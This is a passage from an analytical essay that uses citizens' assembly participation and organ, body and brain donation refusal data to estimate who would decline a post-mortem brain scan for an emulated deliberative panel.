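Ireland has put several assembly recommendations to a national vote, but the results are hard to use as a check on whether the members were typical. In 2017, 87% of the members of its Citizens' Assembly voted against keeping the constitution's near-total ban on abortion unchanged, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban. The members were about 20 points more liberal than the electorate if judged by the first assembly vote, but almost exactly in line with it if judged by the second.

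In 2024, by contrast, voters rejected two constitutional amendments that the government proposed after an assembly on gender equality. The assembly had recommended replacing the constitution's passage about women's duties in the home and extending its protection of the family beyond marriage. In the referendums, 67.7% voted against the amendment on the family and 73.9% against the one on care.

This does not show that the lottery selected unusual people. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the amendment only committed the state to "strive" to support it. Some campaigners opposed the amendment because they thought it too weak. The vote also came almost three years after the recommendations. Members had spent weekends listening to experts and to each other, while voters heard a short campaign. Voters were also self-selected, since fewer than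 half of the electorate voted.

The Good Council shows how deliberation alone can make members' opinions differ from the public's. Afterwards, 87% of the members who answered the survey favoured a wealth tax that exempted the first million euros. Disslbacher and colleagues attribute most of this agreement to taking part, and note that the organisers' website had already presented the same exemption. The members' support for taxing wealth therefore came mainly from who had volunteered, while their agreement on a particular tax came mainly from the meetings. A referendum result could not have distinguished the effect of selection from that of deliberation. A better check on selection is to survey members before they deliberate, as Daw did, and compare their opinions with the public's at that time.

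Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage is even less useful for judging a lottery, because the convention that preceded it included 33 politicians alongside 66 randomly selected citizens (Courant 2021, *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums*).

Critics have nevertheless used such votes to argue that assemblies are politically skewed. *Citizens' Assemblies* (Webb 2025), a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange, compared assembly recommendations with later popular votes in Ireland, the United States and Canada. Voters rejected 58% of the recommendations, which Webb calls less accurate than tossing a coin. The assemblies were also more progressive than the voters in 88% of cases, by 25 percentage points on average. Webb concludes that parliaments should decide contentious questions about conflicting rights.

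The comparison with a coin is weak because there were only 17 cases. Voters rejected ten of the recommendations, and a fair coin would do at least that badly almost a third of the time. The political lean is harder to attribute to chance. If assemblies were equally likely to fall on either side of the public, 15 or more progressive results in 17 would occur about once in 850 attempts, although the cases are not fully independent. But Webb blames both the composition of assemblies and their group dynamics, and comparing final votes cannot show how much each contributes.

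Defenders of assemblies have answered similar criticism without addressing Webb's report. A speaker in *Debating Sortition* says the informed discussion matters at least as much as the random selection. On that view, an assembly should sometimes disagree with the public, because its members have learned things most voters have not. In Ratio's *Citizens’ Assemblies and Deliberative Democracy* (2026), the Irish ambassador to London calls assemblies an effective way to deal with difficult issues and says the public and politicians widely accept them. But the ambassador represents the state that ran them, and acceptance is not evidence that the members were typical.

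Another defence is to ask for less than exact proportions. Kyle Redman, who designs and runs assemblies, debates the complaints about small panels and non-response in *How representative is it really?*. Haselmayer reports that Redman and a co-author think everyone in the population should be able to see someone like themselves on a panel. However, Sweden's most extreme climate sceptics could not have seen anyone like themselves on either panel.

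### From weekends to a scan

Several of the most common reasons Belgians gave for declining would not apply to a post-mortem scan. The emulation would do the deliberating, so nobody would have to give up weekends with their children or miss a wedding. People also could not easily complain that the panel lacked influence if it was going to settle humanity's values. If those who decline assemblies because they are busy or indifferent mostly accepted a scan, more people might agree than these assemblies suggest. But the remaining refusals would then be based more on convictions, so each one would probably distort the panel more than a refusal to attend an assembly does.

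Distrust would carry over to brain scanning and probably grow. The alienated Belgians thought that even volunteers from their own town were working for the political system, so an organiser of brain scans could not expect its independence from the government to reassure such people. People who believe they have little control over their lives may also be less willing to give a stranger control over a copy of themselves. But the high stakes could draw in some opponents. Someone who ignores a climate assembly might volunteer for a panel with real power to try to stop it, though only if they could accept the scan.

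These remedies would work less well for brain scans. €1,200 is generous pay for a weekend, but a healthy person who undergoes a destructive scan cannot spend the fee, and a large payment for a post-mortem scan would appeal most to people who need money now. A more welcoming letter might still persuade people who think their opinion is not worth having.

Assemblies cannot show how many people would refuse a brain scan on religious grounds, because their organisers ask for nothing that a major religion forbids. Organ donation is a better guide, since it involves cutting into the body and many religious authorities have ruled on it.

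## Who declines organ donation

Organ donation is the best-documented case of people refusing to let doctors cut into a body for someone else's benefit. It also resembles a post-mortem scan in its timing, because surgeons usually operate after death and a long delay ruins the organs. The United Kingdom records refusals in unusual detail, and all four of its nations have changed their donation laws since 2015, so its figures also offer some evidence on whether refusers can change their minds.

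### Registers and families

People in the UK can record on a national register that they want to donate their organs (opting in) or that they don't (opting out). The law now treats most adults who record neither choice as willing to donate, which is called deemed or presumed consent. But when a patient in intensive care could become a donor, a specialist nurse still speaks to the family, and doctors don't go ahead without the family's support.

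NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs donation, reports that 41.6% of the population had opted in and 3.9% had opted out in March 2025 (*Opt Out Legislation Summary Report*, 2025). More than half had recorded nothing, and counting them all as refusers would be a mistake. The report attributes a fall in new opt-ins since 2019/20 partly to the end of sign-up partnerships with family doctors and the chemist Boots, so the size of the register depends on how often people are asked to join. In Australia, only 35% of people aged 16 or over have registered, although four in five say they support donation (DonateLife, *The 2025 Australian donation and transplantation data is now available*). Opting out is a better sign of conviction than not registering, because it takes some effort.

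Since 2020, the Dutch donor register has listed adults who ignore repeated letters as having "no objection", separately from those who said yes. Organisers of an invitation lottery could record unanswered letters in the same way, but they could hardly treat them as consent to a brain scan.

In 2024/25 British nurses held 2,911 conversations with families about donation, and 58.8% ended in agreement. Families agreed in 86.5% of cases when the patient had opted in, but in only 48.2% under deemed consent. Registration probably doesn't cause the whole difference, since people who register are likely to have relatives who also favour donation. The overall rate fell to 57% in 2025/26, and NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) counted 167 families who overruled a patient's known wish to donate that year.

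Like organ donation teams, organisers of post-mortem scans would need relatives to cooperate within hours of a death, and families might overrule volunteers more often in some communities than in others. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NHS figures show huge disparity*, when the patient had registered as a donor, 67% of families of South Asian heritage agreed to donation, compared with 85% of other families. If scans followed this pattern, South Asian volunteers would yield about a fifth fewer emulations than the same number of other volunteers.

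### Ethnicity and worldview

Refusal rates differ widely between ethnic groups. In 2024/25, 63% of white families agreed to donation, compared with 33% of Asian and 30% of Black families (NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Ethnicity Differences in Organ Donation and Transplantation*). If people accepted brain scans at these rates, an organiser would need to invite roughly twice as many Asian people as white people for each volunteer. The organiser could easily do this and fill a quota for each group, since none comes close to refusing entirely. It would be harder to find out whether the roughly one-third of Asian and Black families who agree share the views of those who refuse.

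Ethnicity does not help much with this, because each category contains people with very different beliefs. The table compares some groups' shares of new register entries in 2024/25 with their shares of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census.

| Group | Share of population | Share of opt-ins | Share of opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 81.7% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| Indian | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
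| Pakistani | 2.7% | 0.6% | 7.1% |
| Bangladeshi | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Chinese | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Black African | 2.5% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Black Caribbean | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, because the register recorded ethnicity for only 14% of people who opted in and about 80% of those who opted out. If the people with a recorded ethnicity are typical, about six Indian people opted in that year for every one who opted out. Among Pakistani people, nearly two opted out for every one who opted in. About nine in ten Pakistani and Bangladeshi people in England and Wales are Muslim, while the Indian population includes Hindus, Sikhs, Muslims and Christians. An organiser who set a single quota for Asian members could fill it mostly with Indian people and leave out most of the people whose objections made the quota necessary.

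Two-thirds of the people who opted out of organ donation in 2024/25 were white, a category that includes atheists, Catholics and Orthodox Jews. Quotas on religion would therefore be better than quotas on ethnicity, but they would miss non-religious objections.

### The reasons families give

When a family refuses donation, the nurse picks the best-fitting reason from a list. NHS Blood and Transplant publishes the total for each reason from April 2020 to March 2025. Dividing each total by the number of families asked gives the share who refused for that reason.

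| Reason for refusing | White, per 100 families asked | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against religious or cultural beliefs | 0.4 | 19.9 | 14.4 |
| Patient had said no or opted out | 10.0 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Unsure whether the patient would have agreed | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| No surgery on the body, or body should be buried whole | 3.8 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Process takes too long | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Patient had suffered enough | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
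| All other reasons | 6.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Total refusals | 33.0 | 67.2 | 70.3 |

One in five Asian families refused on religious or cultural grounds, compared with about one in 240 white families. The wish to keep the body whole varied much less between groups, which fits the earlier suggestion that people of many worldviews share a concern for bodily integrity. Across all groups, nurses recorded 570 refusals because the family didn't want surgery or wanted to bury the body whole for non-religious reasons, compared with 339 because of religion or culture. So an organiser could lose more people to a dislike of cutting than to religion, but the religious refusals would distort the panel more because so many come from the same communities.

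The recorded reason for a refusal can be incomplete. A patient who told relatives "no organs" may have had a religious motive, but the nurse would record only that the patient had said no. Families who are unsure whether their religion permits donation may also give that doubt as a religious objection.

The nurses' list probably undercounts distrust more than any other reason. Of 5,105 refusals in five years, nurses attributed only four to a belief that doctors had limited the patient's treatment to get organs. Yet a Sikh community health worker told South West Londoner that many people from minorities don't join the register because they think doctors would try less hard to save them. Both could be true, because someone with that fear can opt out years before death, and a grieving family is unlikely to accuse the hospital to a nurse's face. Distrust may therefore be more common than the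 four cases suggest, but one health worker's impression isn't enough to establish how common it is.

### The eyes

British donors can choose which organs and tissues to give, and roughly one in ten withholds the corneas, the clear front layers of the eyes. Donors withhold corneas more often than any other part, even though removing them does not much change how the dead person looks.

*Anything but the Eyes* (Lawlor and Kerridge, 2011) links people's reluctance to donate their eyes to what eyes mean in a person's identity and relationships, and argues that fear of disfigurement does not fully explain it. If this is right, people are most protective of the parts they associate most closely with a person, and many would presumably be at least as protective of the brain.

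The heart is also a common symbol of the self, but fewer people withhold it, which makes it less certain that people withhold their eyes because they associate them with the self. Unlike the eyes, the heart is out of sight. A donated heart also saves a life, while a donated cornea usually restores sight, so people may need a better reason to give up something they would rather keep. The brain is as hidden as the heart, but scanning it would save nobody's life. Whether people refuse because they associate an organ with the self or because the benefit seems too small, an organiser should expect more people to refuse a brain scan than to refuse to donate a kidney, though refusals to donate eyes can't be used to estimate how many more.

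### Whether religious rulings change behaviour

A favourable religious ruling may not bring more believers in. In 1995 the UK's Muslim Law (Shariah) Council issued a ruling supporting organ donation, and in 2019 the British mufti Mohammed Zubair Butt published a detailed opinion permitting it under certain conditions. The consent rate among Asian families hardly changed in the years that followed. It was 31% in 2020/21, between 32% and 34% in the next three years, and 33% in 2024/25. Religion or culture was still the most common reason those families gave for refusing.

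That is weak evidence that rulings have no effect, because many Asian families are not Muslim and a rise among Muslim families might not show in the average. Rulings also take time to reach people, and a family that first hears of one at a hospital bedside may prefer the stricter teaching it grew up with. Muslim scholars still disagree, so someone who dislikes donation can easily find a scholar who forbids it.

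Rulings seem to have mattered more where governments acted on them. Iran's leader Ruhollah Khomeini approved donation from brain-dead patients in 1989, but parliament did not pass a law on it until 2000. Deceased donation was very rare before the law passed, and by the late 2010s Iran had more than ten deceased donors per million people a year. The eleven-year gap suggests the ruling alone was not enough. Iran also trained transplant teams and set up a national system to find donors, and those changes might account for most of the rise.

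A religious ruling had a more direct effect in Singapore. The country's 1987 presumed-consent law excluded Muslims, who could donate only if they registered. After the Islamic Religious Council of Singapore approved their inclusion in 2007, the government extended the law to them in 2008. Muslims who did nothing were then presumed to consent, even if the ruling had not changed their minds. People would have to actively agree to a brain scan, so a similar ruling could remove an obstacle for those who already wanted to accept but would do less for those who had never considered it.

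### Putting registered donors first

A 2008 Israeli law appeals to self-interest by giving some priority for transplants to registered donors and to close relatives of people who donated. Public campaigns began advertising the rule in late 2010. In *Incentivizing Authorization for Deceased Organ Donation With Organ Allocation Priority* (2016), Stoler and colleagues found that families agreed to 45.0% of donation requests in 1998–2010 and 55.1% in 2011–2015.

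The priority rule may not explain all of the ten-point rise. The campaigns publicised donation as well as the rule, and Israel passed a law on determining brain death in the same year, partly to answer religious concerns. There was also no comparable group of Israelis exempt from the rule. Still, the rise shows that many refusals were not fixed, even in a country with strong religious objections.

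The Israeli donor card also lets people make their donation conditional on approval from a clergyman their family chooses. Someone who never intends to donate could therefore register just to get priority for a transplant. Kessler and Roth (2014) tested this kind of loophole in a laboratory game. Most players used it when they could, which eliminated the extra donations that the priority rule had produced.

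Priority works for organs because people who refuse to give one may still want to receive one. An equivalent for scans is hard to think of. Organisers could promise volunteers a place in some future emulated society, but that would attract people who already hope to be uploaded and would not persuade anyone who thinks an emulation is an impostor.

### Presuming consent

Wales introduced deemed consent in December 2015. Welsh families agreed to about 58% of requests in 2015/16 and about 77% in 2018/19. Madden and colleagues (2020) compared Wales with England, which had not yet changed its law, over the three years from January 2016. Overall consent was 68% in Wales and 65% in England. After adjusting for differences between patients, they estimated that the odds of consent were about twice as high in Wales by the end of the period. The effect took almost three years to become statistically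 clear. It appeared in donation after brain death, when a ventilator keeps the heart beating, but not in donation after circulatory death, when doctors withdraw treatment and the heart stops.

The gain did not last. The table gives the share of families who agreed in each nation, from NHS Blood and Transplant.

| Nation | Law changed | 2020/21 | 2022/23 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | December 2015 | 69.1% | 60.8% | 57.2% |
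| England | May 2020 | 68.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| Scotland | March 2021 | 73.3% | 66.9% | 63.1% |
| Northern Ireland | June 2023 | 78.9% | 64.9% | 59.0% |

The consent rate in Wales is now roughly what it was when the law there changed. In England consent has fallen under the new law, but that law came into force during the first wave of Covid-19. The pandemic made the law's effect harder to measure, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports*. Across the UK, consent was 68% before the pandemic (NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes*), 11 percentage points higher than in 2025/26.

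The new laws do not seem to be the main cause of the fall. In Northern Ireland, consent dropped by 14 points between 2020/21 and 2022/23, before the law changed there, and it dropped faster than in England. This comparison rests on only 76 conversations in the first year and 114 in the last, and publicity about the coming law may have affected families early. Even so, something common to all four nations, such as the pandemic or a general change in attitudes, seems a better explanation.

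Part of the fall in consent comes from a change in how patients die. In the Scottish Government's *Scottish Donation and Transplant Group written update* (2025), the UK's director of donation attributes a shortage of donors partly to a shift from brain death to circulatory death. Families agree less often after circulatory death. In 2024/25, 56% of white families agreed after circulatory death and 75% after brain death. Brain death accounted for about half of the cases in which nurses asked white families in 2020/21, and about a third in 2024/25. If that share had stayed the same, consent among white families would have fallen from 75% to about 66% instead of 63%, so the shift accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop.

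Deemed consent may also put some people off. *Hidden flaws*, by the psychologist Eamonn Ferguson, describes a study in which relatives agreed to donation less often under deemed consent. They were also less certain of the patient's wishes, but their lower agreement was explained by how much they expected to regret a mistaken refusal, not by this uncertainty. Ferguson adds that under such a law a gift can start to look like "state-sanctioned theft", and that people are swayed more by seeing others leave a register than by seeing others join. People across the UK recorded about 502,000 opt-outs in 2020/21, the year England changed its law, compared with 121,000 in 2024/25. Many of those who opted out in 2020/21 had probably objected for years without needing to tell anyone.

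The main lesson for brain scans is probably that publicity can affect who refuses. A worldwide lottery would make many people decide for the first time whether they object, and those who refused publicly could influence others in their communities. If refusal spread through a congregation, the panel would lose people who share a worldview, even if few of them had firmly objected at first.

### How a scan would differ

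Organ donation is comparable only to a brain scan done after death, because a family that agrees to donate a dead man's kidneys would not necessarily have agreed to let him die for the donation.

Brain-dead donors are the most useful to transplant surgeons but would be of little use for emulation, because their brains have lost function and often begin to break down while a ventilator keeps the other organs healthy. Organisers would need patients whose brains were still in good condition when the heart stopped. These patients' deaths would be closer to circulatory deaths, after which families agree to donation less often. A common complaint about organ donation is the delay, often a day or more, while doctors test the organs and find recipients. Organisers could avoid this complaint because a scanning team would want to preserve the brain at once.

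A donated organ also goes to a particular patient who would otherwise be ill or die, and this appears to affect willingness to donate a great deal. People from ethnic minorities made up 12.6% of the dead patients who were eligible to donate in 2024/25 but only 7.1% of deceased donors. Among living donors, most of whom give a kidney to someone they know, they made up 14.5%, much closer to their 18% share of the population. Greater need for kidneys in Asian and Black families explains some of this, but many people who would refuse surgery on a dead relative to help a stranger clearly accept surgery themselves to help a brother or daughter. An emulated deliberator would help humanity in general rather than a particular person. In this respect, donating a body or brain to research is more like being scanned.

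A transplanted kidney has no memories or opinions, so objections to being copied don't apply to organ donation. A Catholic who carries a donor card could therefore refuse a brain scan, while a man who would never donate a kidney might agree to be scanned because he expects to wake up afterwards.

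## Who declines to give a body or a brain

Some people leave their whole body to a medical school, where students learn anatomy from it. Others leave their brain to a brain bank, which stores tissue for research on disease. These are the closest existing acts to agreeing to a post-mortem scan, because staff have to start soon after the death, they cut up what they receive, and the gift saves no particular patient. But as with organ donation, nobody makes a copy of the donor, so we can't tell from donation figures how many people would object to emulation itself.

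### Donors who volunteer unasked

Medical schools mostly wait for donors to contact them. Bolt, Eisinga and colleagues report in *Over My Dead Body* that only 0.1% of the Dutch population has registered to give their body, and that this is enough to supply the roughly 650 bodies a year that Dutch anatomists need. It would be wrong to count the other 99.9% as refusers, because most have probably never had to decide. A medical school with enough bodies has little reason to ask them.

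Programmes also turn willing people away. The University of Otago in New Zealand has to embalm a body within 24 hours, so it normally can't take donors who die outside its area. It also declines people whose first wish is to donate organs, because embalming works badly after organs have been removed. A profile of its donors therefore leaves out anyone who would give their body but would rather donate their organs.

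Brain banks recruit more actively. Some sign up patients at clinics for particular diseases, some look for healthy volunteers, and some telephone the families of people about to undergo an autopsy. Even so, many people have never heard of them. *A Survey of Community Perceptions on Brain Donation for Research* (Sweeney, Rush and colleagues, 2025) questioned 225 Australians who were not brain donors. Of the 170 who had registered to donate organs or their body, 55% didn't know they could donate their brain, and 50% thought their registration already covered it (respondents could choose both answers). Six of the 225 had tried to sign up as brain donors and failed. The paper also cites an American survey of 3,279 people in which the main reason for not taking part was that nobody had asked.

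A group can therefore make up a low share of donors mostly for reasons other than refusal. *Attitudes, Beliefs and Knowledge About Brain Donation Among Black Americans* (Caban-Holt, Cuccaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that African Americans make up about 2% of brain donations to the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center in the United States. Yet *African-American and Caucasian participation in postmortem human brain donation for neuropsychiatric research* (Deep-Soboslay, Mighdoll and colleagues, 2019) found that when researchers telephoned bereaved families in and around Washington and Baltimore, 57.0% of Black families and 74.1% of white families agreed to donate a relative's brain. If Black people were 13% of those asked, roughly their share of the American population, and everyone else agreed at the white rate, Black people would be about 10% of donors. Most of the gap between 10%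 and 2% presumably comes from who joins Alzheimer's research, whom its staff approach and whose autopsies go ahead.

The organisers of an invitation lottery would make the same request to everyone they reached, so they can learn more from studies that asked a defined group of people than from lists of donors.

### Religion among body donors

The Otago anatomist Jon Cornwall and his colleagues surveyed people who registered as body donors in 2010 in New Zealand, Ireland and South Africa, and received 200 replies, 123 of them from New Zealand. The University of Otago reports that atheists and agnostics made up a larger share of donors than of the general population in all three countries. Among donors with a religion, Christianity was the most common. Most donors described their politics as moderate or centrist.

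Polish donors show a similar pattern in a much more religious country. Of the 241 who answered a question about religion, 76% were Catholic and 19.5% atheist, according to *“Mortui Vivos Docent” or Who Gives His Body to Science?*. In Poland's 2021 census, about nine in ten of those who answered the religion question were Catholic and just under one in ten had no religion. Atheists therefore seem to be at least twice as common among the donors as in the population. But about half of the donors said they practised their religion, so the programme also attracted practising Catholics.

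The Polish list included no Muslims, Jews or Hindus. This is almost no evidence that they refuse. The three groups together make up well under 1% of Poland's population, so a random sample of 241 Poles could easily include none of them.

Asking believers and non-believers the same question in a survey avoids the problem of who volunteers. In *Body donation under Italy's recent legal reforms*, non-believers among Italian medical students and staff were more willing than believers to give their body. *Moral identity internalization and symbolization in relation to body donation willingness* reports the same pattern among 2,327 Chinese students of medicine, nursing and related subjects. Of the 2,234 students without a religion, 549 (25%) were willing, compared with 11 of the 93 religious students (12%). *In death there is life* reports that 44 of 150 people at a university in the United Arab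 Emirates were willing. Religion was the most common reason for reluctance, chosen by 38 of the 88 people who gave one.

If the Chinese students accepted a post-mortem scan in these proportions, an organiser would need to invite about twice as many religious as non-religious students for each volunteer, which is easy to arrange. The surveys are of little use for predicting actual acceptance rates, though, because agreeing in a questionnaire does not commit anyone to donating. In *Public perspectives on body and organ donation in Türkiye*, 2.3% of 16,738 mostly young respondents said they had already pledged their body, more than 20 times the share of registered body donors in the Netherlands. Some may have confused this with registering as an organ donor. Sweeney and colleagues describe that mistake among students in Sydney, many of whom said they had left their body to research through a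 register that covers only transplants.

Taiwan is the clearest case of a religious movement increasing donation. *Body Donation Registration in Taiwan* reports that about 40,000 people have pledged their bodies to the medical simulation centre at Tzu Chi University. The Buddhist nun Cheng Yen, whose charity founded the university, encourages body donation. The pledges equal about 0.17% of Taiwan's population, a higher share than in the Netherlands, despite the Pure Land and Confucian objections to disturbing or cutting the dead. A rule that seems to forbid scanning may therefore stop fewer people than its wording suggests if a leader they trust interprets it generously.

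The Taiwanese donors were also less anxious about death than a comparison group, but the finding mentioned earlier was that people who fear death are more accepting of mind uploading. A post-mortem scan might attract less anxious people because they don't mind what happens to their remains, and more anxious people because they hope to wake up. Body donation offers no prospect of waking up, so donation figures may understate how many people would accept a scan.

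### How often people agree to give a brain

Toro, Eromosele and colleagues (2025), in *Organ Donation for Research Biobanking Among Historically Marginalized Racial and Ethnic Groups*, reviewed 18 studies, nearly all about brains, with 12,124 participants in total. The table combines some of their figures with results from four other studies. The first row comes from Deep-Soboslay and colleagues. *Consent for Brain Tissue Donation after Intracerebral Haemorrhage* covers patients who had bled into the brain. *Promise and challenges of dystonia brain banking* is about X-linked dystonia-parkinsonism, a rare inherited movement disorder that mainly affects Filipinos. The last row comes from Singh, Arulogun and colleagues (2022), in *Biological sample donation and informed consent for neurobiobanking*.

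| People asked | Number | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of people undergoing autopsy, eastern United States | 1,213 | Relatives, by phone that day | White 74%, Black 57% |
| Americans over 65 | 233 | The person | White 75%, Black 49% |
| Participants at an American Alzheimer's centre | 2,557 | The person | 59% overall, Latino 51% |
| People with multiple sclerosis, United States and Canada | 4,520 | The person, in a survey | 62% |
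| Patients with a brain haemorrhage | 185 | The patient or nearest relative | 49% |
| Dystonia-parkinsonism patients whose decision is known | 59 | Mostly relatives | 73% |
| Adults in Ghana and Nigeria | 1,015 | The person, in a survey | 19% |

Most of these rates are surprisingly high. Deep-Soboslay and colleagues telephoned strangers on the day of a relative's autopsy, often after a suicide or an overdose, and more than two-thirds of those they reached agreed to donate the brain. To get 100 brains from each group at these rates, an organiser would have to approach about 135 white families and 175 Black ones.

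Many of the people in the table could hope to help their families or others with the same condition, which a scan for a panel on humanity's values would not do. Of the 91 people who agreed in the haemorrhage study, 57% mentioned the potential benefit to others with the same condition. Older Black Americans told researchers that they cared most about helping their own families, especially where Alzheimer's disease ran in the family. Several groups had already joined research studies, so the most suspicious people had probably dropped out before anyone mentioned their brains.

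Ethnic differences are not consistent either. Latino participants agreed less often than average at the Alzheimer's centre in the table. But Boise, Hinton and colleagues surveyed research volunteers from four ethnic groups at 15 such centres for *Willingness to be a brain donor* (2017), and found that being Latino predicted greater willingness to donate. The results may differ only because the centres recruited differently.

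### Wholeness, distrust and the family

Boise and colleagues found that volunteers were less willing to donate if they believed the body should be whole at burial or worried that researchers would not treat it with respect. In a related project, *Will My Soul Go to Heaven If They Take My Brain?*, they held 18 focus groups with 61 research participants and 34 relatives. Many concerns were similar among African American, Chinese, white and Latino participants. Some people in the studies Toro and colleagues reviewed wondered whether removing the brain would affect the soul or its passage to the afterlife.

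The best figures on how common such beliefs are come from Singh and colleagues, who asked people in seven communities in Ghana and Nigeria why they would or would not donate. Of the 824 who were unwilling, 46.6% wanted to go back to God complete, and a favourable ruling from a church or a mufti might not change their minds. Only 15.2% said donation was against their religion. Another 11.4% feared that others would think they were involved in the occult. The sample was 63% Christian and 36% Muslim.

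Distrust was also common. In Ghana and Nigeria, 27.6% of the unwilling distrusted the medical system. Toro and colleagues call mistrust the leading reason for unwillingness in the studies they reviewed, most of them from the United States. Some Black participants feared that signing a consent form would limit their choices about care at the end of life. British nurses recorded almost no refusals of organ donation because of distrust, and these answers add to the suspicion that they undercount it.

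Many refusals don't reflect a firm view. In the haemorrhage study, the most common reason among the 94 who declined was that the nearest relative felt unable to decide. Such refusals lower the acceptance rate but probably do little to distort a panel, unless indecision is more common in some communities than in others.

Relatives can also refuse after a person has agreed to donate. Glover, Shah and colleagues report in *Perceived Impediments to Completed Brain Autopsies Among Diverse Older Adults* that older Black and Latino Americans who had signed up as brain donors worried that their families would prefer a traditional burial. Among the dystonia-parkinsonism patients, 15 families refused after the death, whereas only one patient had refused while alive. Toro and colleagues also reviewed a study of 690 deceased organ donors, in which families declined to allow research in 9% of cases when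 the donor was white, 16% when the donor was Black and 24% for other minorities. Families refused more often when the donors had not authorised donation themselves.

A family veto could bias a panel, because the volunteers most likely to lose their place may be those who disagree with their relatives, such as an atheist from a devout family. Organisers could reduce the problem by letting volunteers name someone other than their next of kin to carry out their wishes, where the law allows it.

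### The brain compared with other organs

Sweeney and colleagues come closest to showing how many people who would donate a kidney would refuse to donate their brain. Three-quarters of their 225 respondents had registered as organ donors. When asked about donating their brains, 45% of respondents definitely wanted to, 39% would consider it, 12% were unsure and only 4% would definitely refuse. Of the 36 who were unsure or opposed, 14 disliked the thought of donating any organ after death, so their reluctance was not specific to the brain.

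This is probably too optimistic. Sweeney and colleagues recruited through Facebook advertisements and the newsletters of organisations that work with their brain bank, and about two-thirds of the respondents had been to university. Still, they cite an earlier survey with a similar result, in which only 5% of 200 older British adults thought the brain was different enough from other organs to affect their decision. That is less than the one in ten British donors who withhold their corneas. The comparison is loose, because one figure comes from a survey and the other from a donor register, but it weakens the argument that people who protect their eyes would protect their brains at least as much.

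Other evidence suggests that the brain does matter more. *When Biobanks Meet Religion*, a study of Polish medical students, reports that some people regard the brain, heart, blood or eyes as sacred or as the essence of humanity, and that brains are among the most controversial samples to ask for. One Australian respondent told Sweeney and colleagues that thinking about a specific organ was more uncomfortable than agreeing to "organ" donation in general. An invitation to be scanned could hardly avoid mentioning the brain, so it might cause similar discomfort.

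Part of the resistance may be to research rather than to giving up the brain. In a sample of 143 people at a Mexican university, 91% would donate organs after death but only 71% would leave their body to science (*Willingness toward post-mortem body donation to science at a Mexican university*). At least 29 people, about a fifth of the sample, would therefore donate organs but not leave their body to science. They may have objected to research or to giving the whole body, and the survey can't separate the two reasons.

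Singh and colleagues asked the same people about several kinds of sample and found that 75.3% would give blood for research, but only 18.8% would donate their brain after death. Nearly three times as many, 55.1%, would let researchers share images of their brain. This suggests that many of those who want to return to God complete might accept a non-destructive scan. But a medical image can't think or speak, and people might feel differently about one that could.

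The answers were somewhat inconsistent. Almost 37% agreed that researchers could share their brain tissue, but about half as many were willing to donate any. Only one in ten had heard of brain donation before the survey, so many probably formed an opinion as they answered. Many people invited to be scanned would probably do the same.

### What happened when recruiters changed their methods

Deep-Soboslay and colleagues describe a study of strokes and dementia in which the share of participants whose autopsies went ahead rose from 2% to 29% after the study introduced a recruitment programme for African Americans. The Minority Aging Research Study in the United States also increased participation by holding educational sessions, visiting participants individually and meeting their families separately. In one study of older Black Americans, a single group discussion improved neither their knowledge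 of brain donation nor their trust in researchers.

Helping families seems to matter too. Staff of the dystonia-parkinsonism brain bank helped with funeral arrangements, which families gave as one of their reasons for agreeing. In an Australian brain-cancer programme, everyone who consented went on to donate. *"I'm standing next to him, I'm supporting him"* attributes this to frank conversations with relatives when the patient signed up. But the researchers didn't interview people who had decided against donating, and patients who know they are dying have less time to drop out.

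Practical problems can prevent as many brain donations as refusal does. The dystonia-parkinsonism bank failed to collect 44 of 80 brains. In 18 cases, families told the bank too late. In seven more, the families had agreed, but monsoons, Covid-19 travel restrictions or similar obstacles prevented collection. Organisers of post-mortem scans would face the same difficulties, and would miss more people from remote areas and poor countries unless they paid for local teams.

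Toro and colleagues report that some people with religious doubts became open to donating once they learned that it would hardly affect the body's appearance or the burial. A scanning team could truthfully offer the same reassurance, but the new volunteers from a religious community would then be mostly people whose objection rested on a mistake about the procedure. Someone who believes they will need an intact brain in the next life has not made that mistake, and better information gives them no reason to accept, so the firmest objectors would still be missing.

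### Missing or thinly present

No broad group in these studies refuses completely. Practising Catholics give their bodies in Poland, 40,000 people have pledged theirs to a Buddhist university in Taiwan, and even in Ghana and Nigeria almost one person in five would donate a brain. Only six people in the whole Ghanaian and Nigerian sample were neither Christian nor Muslim, so at least 185 of the 191 willing donors were one or the other. If acceptance rates for a post-mortem scan were similar, a worldwide lottery would easily yield volunteers from every large religion.

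A panel with the right numbers of Christians and Muslims could still greatly underrepresent particular beliefs about what happens at death. In Singh and colleagues' survey, 384 people, or 38% of the whole sample, gave the wish to return to God complete as a reason for refusing. The researchers did not ask willing respondents whether they shared this wish, but 30% of the willing said they would not need their brain after death. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the willing also hoped to return to God complete. A panel drawn from the willing would then contain 10% who held this hope, compared with about 40% of everyone surveyed.

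The haemorrhage study contains a trace of the same selection. Ten of the 91 people who agreed gave as a reason that the body is merely a physical shell. People with this view of what a person is would be especially comfortable with a scan.

For small communities with strict rules, there is too little evidence to say whether anyone would accept. Toro and colleagues found few or no data on American Indians, Asians and Pacific Islanders, and none of the 18 studies took place in New Zealand. Melanie Cheung's work with donated brain tissue in Auckland is about how to treat such tissue according to Māori custom, so it can't show how many Māori would agree to donate, or whether those who agreed would think like those who refused.

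Brain banks could fairly easily find out whether donors and refusers hold different beliefs. Before requesting the brain, they could ask people whether they think a person needs a whole body after death, then compare the answers of those who agree to donate with those of people who decline. Deep-Soboslay and colleagues collected a detailed history from every family that agreed, but ended the call without asking anything more when a family declined.

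## What surveys on mind uploading show

Surveys on mind uploading ask directly about being emulated, which brain donors do not expect. Most measure whether people approve when a fictional character uploads himself, and only a few small ones ask people whether they would upload themselves.

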